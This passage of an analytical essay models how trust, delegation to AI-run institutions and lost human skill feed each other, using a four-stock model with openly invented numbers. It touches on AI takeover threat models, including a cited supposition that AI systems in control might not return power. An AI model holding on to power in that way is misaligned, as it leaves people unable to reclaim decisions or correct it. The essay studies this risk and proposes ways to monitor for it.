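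Lai and colleagues cite Slovic for the claim that trust is far easier to destroy than to rebuild, but their equations are linear, so trust returns from a rise as fast as from an equal fall. They acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the parameters to data. They also distinguish how much people trust a system from how well that trust recovers from a shock, which is useful because a highly trusted system can recover badly and a distrusted one can be stable.

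### Models in which skill and delegation affect each other

Two other models explain delegation without referring to trust. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, by Huang and Vishnoi (2026), a person delegates more when AI does better than they do alone. Their skill grows with practice and decays without it. If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill always settles at one level. If the person adjusts that share to what works best, they can end up with high skill and no delegation or with no skill and full delegation, and a small difference at the start can decide which. Better AI makes the second outcome more likely. AI can also raise performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than if the person had never used AI.

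*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) adds social pressure to delegate. It also makes relearning depend on both practice and remaining skill, because people learn more slowly when they have little to build on. It estimates how fast people forget from studies of skills they had handed to machines. The estimated rates correspond to time constants of about 1 year for endoscopists who had used AI to find growths in the colon, 8 years for drivers who relied on GPS, and 42 years for airline pilots.

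Each of these estimates rests on a single observed decline, and the one for drivers is especially doubtful because Park and colleagues inferred a 30 percent loss of skill from a correlation. They also fitted their skill equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. This tests the skill equation, but not the claim that people delegate because AI is more capable.

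An institution's capacity also includes its staff, budget and legal standing, which may decay at quite different rates from an individual's skill. Some of this capacity may disappear before any delegation, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, because few people will train for work they expect AI to take over. Shared knowledge can erode too. MIT describes an economic model in which accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn for themselves, and that learning sustains the knowledge everyone draws on. The model also has a critical threshold.

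There is little evidence for the loop as a whole. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) notes that separate studies support the loop's individual links, but that no study has followed people over time to test the full sequence from delegation to lost practice, lost capacity and further delegation. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that there is almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves.

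Of these models of lost control, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) comes closest to including a trust stock. It tracks the chance that a person does what an AI advisor recommends instead of what they would have done anyway. This chance grows with use and fades with disuse, so an advisor can use its current influence to gain more. But the variable measures actual reliance, not willingness to rely, and it covers one person instead of a public choosing between institutions.

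### An illustrative model with four stocks

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers. It has stocks for trust in human-run institutions (H), trust in AI-run institutions (A), delegation (D) and human capacity (C), all on a scale from 0 to 1. Time is in years.

dA/dt = (performance of AI-run institutions − A) / τ for A

dH/dt = (0.25 + 0.4 × C − H) / τ for H

dD/dt = 0.5 + 2 × (A − H) − D

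dC/dt = (1 − D − C) / 10

The trust equations close gaps as before, and their time constants can be longer for rises than for falls. The performance of human-run institutions rises with capacity, from 0.25 with no capacity to 0.65 with capacity intact. Delegation moves toward a target that depends on which kind of institution people trust more, with a time constant of one year. The target is 0.5 when people trust both kinds equally, and it always stays between 0 and 1. Capacity moves toward the share of decisions that people still make, with a time constant of 10 years.

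The main feedback loop reinforces delegation. If delegation rises by 0.10, capacity eventually falls by 0.10. Human-run institutions then perform 0.04 worse, trust in them falls by 0.04, and the target for delegation rises by another 0.08. Each round adds 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the total change eventually levels off at five times the original.

For example, suppose both kinds of institution perform at 0.45, and delegation and capacity are both 0.50. The AI-run institutions then improve to 0.50. If capacity stayed the same, delegation would rise to 0.60. With the loop, delegation eventually reaches 1.00 and capacity falls to zero. This is very slow because the loop lengthens capacity's time constant from 10 years to more than 50. An observer who checked after five years would see a modest rise in delegation and could easily miss that it was on course to reach 1.00.

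### A failure in an AI-run institution

Suppose that AI-run institutions normally perform at 0.70 and people trust them accordingly, while trust in human-run institutions is 0.45. Delegation and capacity are both 0.50, and delegation is rising. A serious failure then cuts trust in AI to 0.40, just below trust in human-run institutions. The AI developer fixes the fault at once, so trust in AI starts to return to 0.70:

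trust in AI after t years = 0.70 − 0.30 × e^(−t/τ)

For simplicity, the table holds trust in human-run institutions at 0.45. Trust in AI rises back above that level when t is 0.18 × τ. This takes 0.4 years with a recovery constant of 2 years, and 1.1 years with a constant of 6 years.

| | No failure | Failure, 2-year recovery constant | Failure, 6-year recovery constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regains the lead after | Never loses it | 0.4 years | 1.1 years |
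| Delegation after 1 year | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Delegation after 5 years | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Delegation after 10 years | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Capacity after 5 years | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Capacity after 10 years | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

If trust in AI recovers more slowly after a failure, people also delegate decisions to AI more slowly. In total, humans make 3.6 more years' worth of decisions than they would have without the failure, compared with 1.2 more when trust recovers faster.

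However, one failure does almost nothing to rebuild capacity. Even if people took back every decision until AI regained the lead, capacity would rise only from 0.50 to 0.55 in those 1.1 years, closing about 10 percent of its gap. The table probably also understates delegation in later years. By year 10, capacity in the slow-recovery case is 0.37. Human-run institutions would then perform at 0.40, so trust in them would not stay at 0.45.

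Repeated failures matter much more. If a failure of this size happens every five years, trust in AI averages 0.58 with the 2-year recovery constant and 0.34 with the 6-year one. With the capacity loop running, AI ends up making nearly all decisions under the 2-year constant, while people end up making nearly all of them under the 6-year one. The recovery constant determines the outcome here, and nobody has measured it for an AI-run institution.

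The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, states that trust erodes "3-10x" faster than it builds, but gives no derivation. If trust falls with a time constant of 2 years, that range implies recovery constants of 6 to 20 years. With a 20-year recovery constant, AI would need 3.6 years to regain the lead after a single failure. In that time, capacity would close about 31 percent of its gap if people took back every decision. A modeler can use the range to test how sensitive the results are, but not as evidence.

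### A failure in a human-run institution

When human-run institutions fail, the same asymmetry increases delegation instead of reducing it. Suppose people make all the decisions, capacity is 1, and trust is 0.65 in human-run institutions and 0.40 in AI. A scandal then cuts trust in human-run institutions to 0.35. It exceeds trust in AI again after the same 0.4 years with faster recovery or 1.1 years with slower recovery, but delegation amounts to 1.2 years' worth of decisions in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

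Human-run institutions also lose capacity while AI makes some of the decisions, because people get less practice. Even without counting the further delegation this causes, capacity falls to about 0.92 with the 2-year constant and 0.83 with the 6-year one. In the 6-year case, trust would then be recovering toward 0.58 instead of 0.65. AI-run institutions don't have this handicap, since an AI system can perform just as well after a few years of disuse.

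If both kinds of institution fail equally often and trust in both recovers equally slowly, the effects on the gap between the two levels of trust largely cancel out. Giving both the same asymmetry between loss and recovery may therefore hardly affect delegation. The difference between the two recovery time constants matters more than their length.

The two kinds of trust may also affect each other, though researchers disagree about the direction. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes a common view that people who trust their institutions are more likely to trust AI, because they expect those institutions to manage it responsibly. But it also cites Molina and Sundar's finding that distrust of people can raise trust in AI. People who see officials as corrupt may expect AI to be less so.

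This could change the outcome of the worked case. Suppose that when AI fails, trust in the human-run institutions that approved it falls by a fifth as much as trust in AI. After the failure, trust in AI is 0.40 and trust in human-run institutions is 0.39, so AI never loses the lead. Suppose instead that a scandal in human-run institutions raises trust in AI by a fifth of the trust those institutions lose, and that this boost fades as trust in them recovers. Human-run institutions would then need 0.7 or 2.2 years to regain the lead, twice as long as before.

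### If cost and competition drive delegation

In the illustrative model, the target for delegation depends only on public trust, whereas in the other accounts competition or performance drives delegation. A company may automate its decisions because its rivals have, even if its customers strongly dislike the idea.

A modeler can allow for this by giving public trust only part of the weight in setting the target for delegation. Suppose competition alone would push delegation to 1.00, and trust gets a fifth of the weight. Right after the AI failure, the target is then 0.88 instead of 0.40. The failure keeps only 0.2 or 0.7 years' worth of decisions in human hands, depending on the recovery constant, so the asymmetry barely matters.

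The right weight probably differs between institutions. Voters can remove a mayor who automates the benefits office, but they have much less influence over a trading firm. A modeler could estimate the weight by checking whether agencies slowed their use of AI after scandals that left its cost and performance unchanged. Until then, it makes sense to run the model with weights from 0 to 1. If the result hardly changes, the modeler can leave trust out.

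### If AI-run institutions deserve the trust

Slow recovery of trust in AI can harm people if they trusted AI-run institutions because those institutions worked better. In the first worked case, AI-run institutions perform at 0.70 and human-run ones at 0.45. If those figures reflect real performance, every decision that people take back is likely to be worse, and the slower recovery does the public three times as much harm as the faster one.

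But the public judges institutions by their perceived performance, which can improve because people stop noticing errors. Suppose the perceived performance of AI-run institutions is 1 − 0.6 × C, where C is human capacity, because people need that capacity to spot mistakes. Perceived performance is then 0.70 when capacity is 0.50 and 1 when capacity is zero, although the institutions make as many errors as before. This equation expresses Sahoo's legitimacy paradox and strengthens the model's reinforcing loop. A rise of 0.10 in delegation eventually raises the target for delegation by 0.20 instead of 0.08, so small increases can grow until AI makes every decision.

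Recovered trust doesn't prove that an institution behaved well. Lai and colleagues point out that trust may return because complaints died down without anyone addressing them.

Even when trust is well deserved, people may be unable to change course later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI, or temporary delegation, amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. By that standard, full delegation in the illustrative model isn't permanent disempowerment, because capacity starts to recover as soon as people take decisions back. A modeler could represent permanent loss by making relearning proportional to remaining capacity, much as Park and colleagues do. Rebuilding from 0.05 to 0.50 would then take as long as going from 0.50 to 0.95, and with no capacity left, recovery would never begin.

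### If distrust has no effect

A public can distrust an institution and still be unable to change it. As AI supplies more of the revenue and work that the state now needs from its citizens, the state loses less by ignoring an angry public. The model could represent this by reducing the weight on public trust as delegation rises, for example by setting the weight to 1 − D, where D is the share of decisions made by AI. Trust would then have a weight of 0.9 when AI makes a tenth of the decisions and 0.1 when it makes nine-tenths. A scandal that could stop the handover early on might have almost no effect twenty years later.

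Lost skill is only one obstacle to taking decisions back from AI. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux adds that AI systems in control might not return power, and that removing them from many connected institutions would be costly and complex. Neither obstacle depends on how much the public trusts AI, so the model needs a separate variable for people's ability to take decisions back.

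Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. These are good measures of delegation, but a falling override rate could mean that the system is making fewer mistakes, that people trust it more, or that they can no longer tell when it is wrong. An agency could narrow this down by occasionally inserting a known error and seeing whether its staff catch it. If they do, overrides have probably become rare because the system improved. If they don't, the agency could ask them to work through the same case without the system to see whether they still have the skill and have merely stopped checking.
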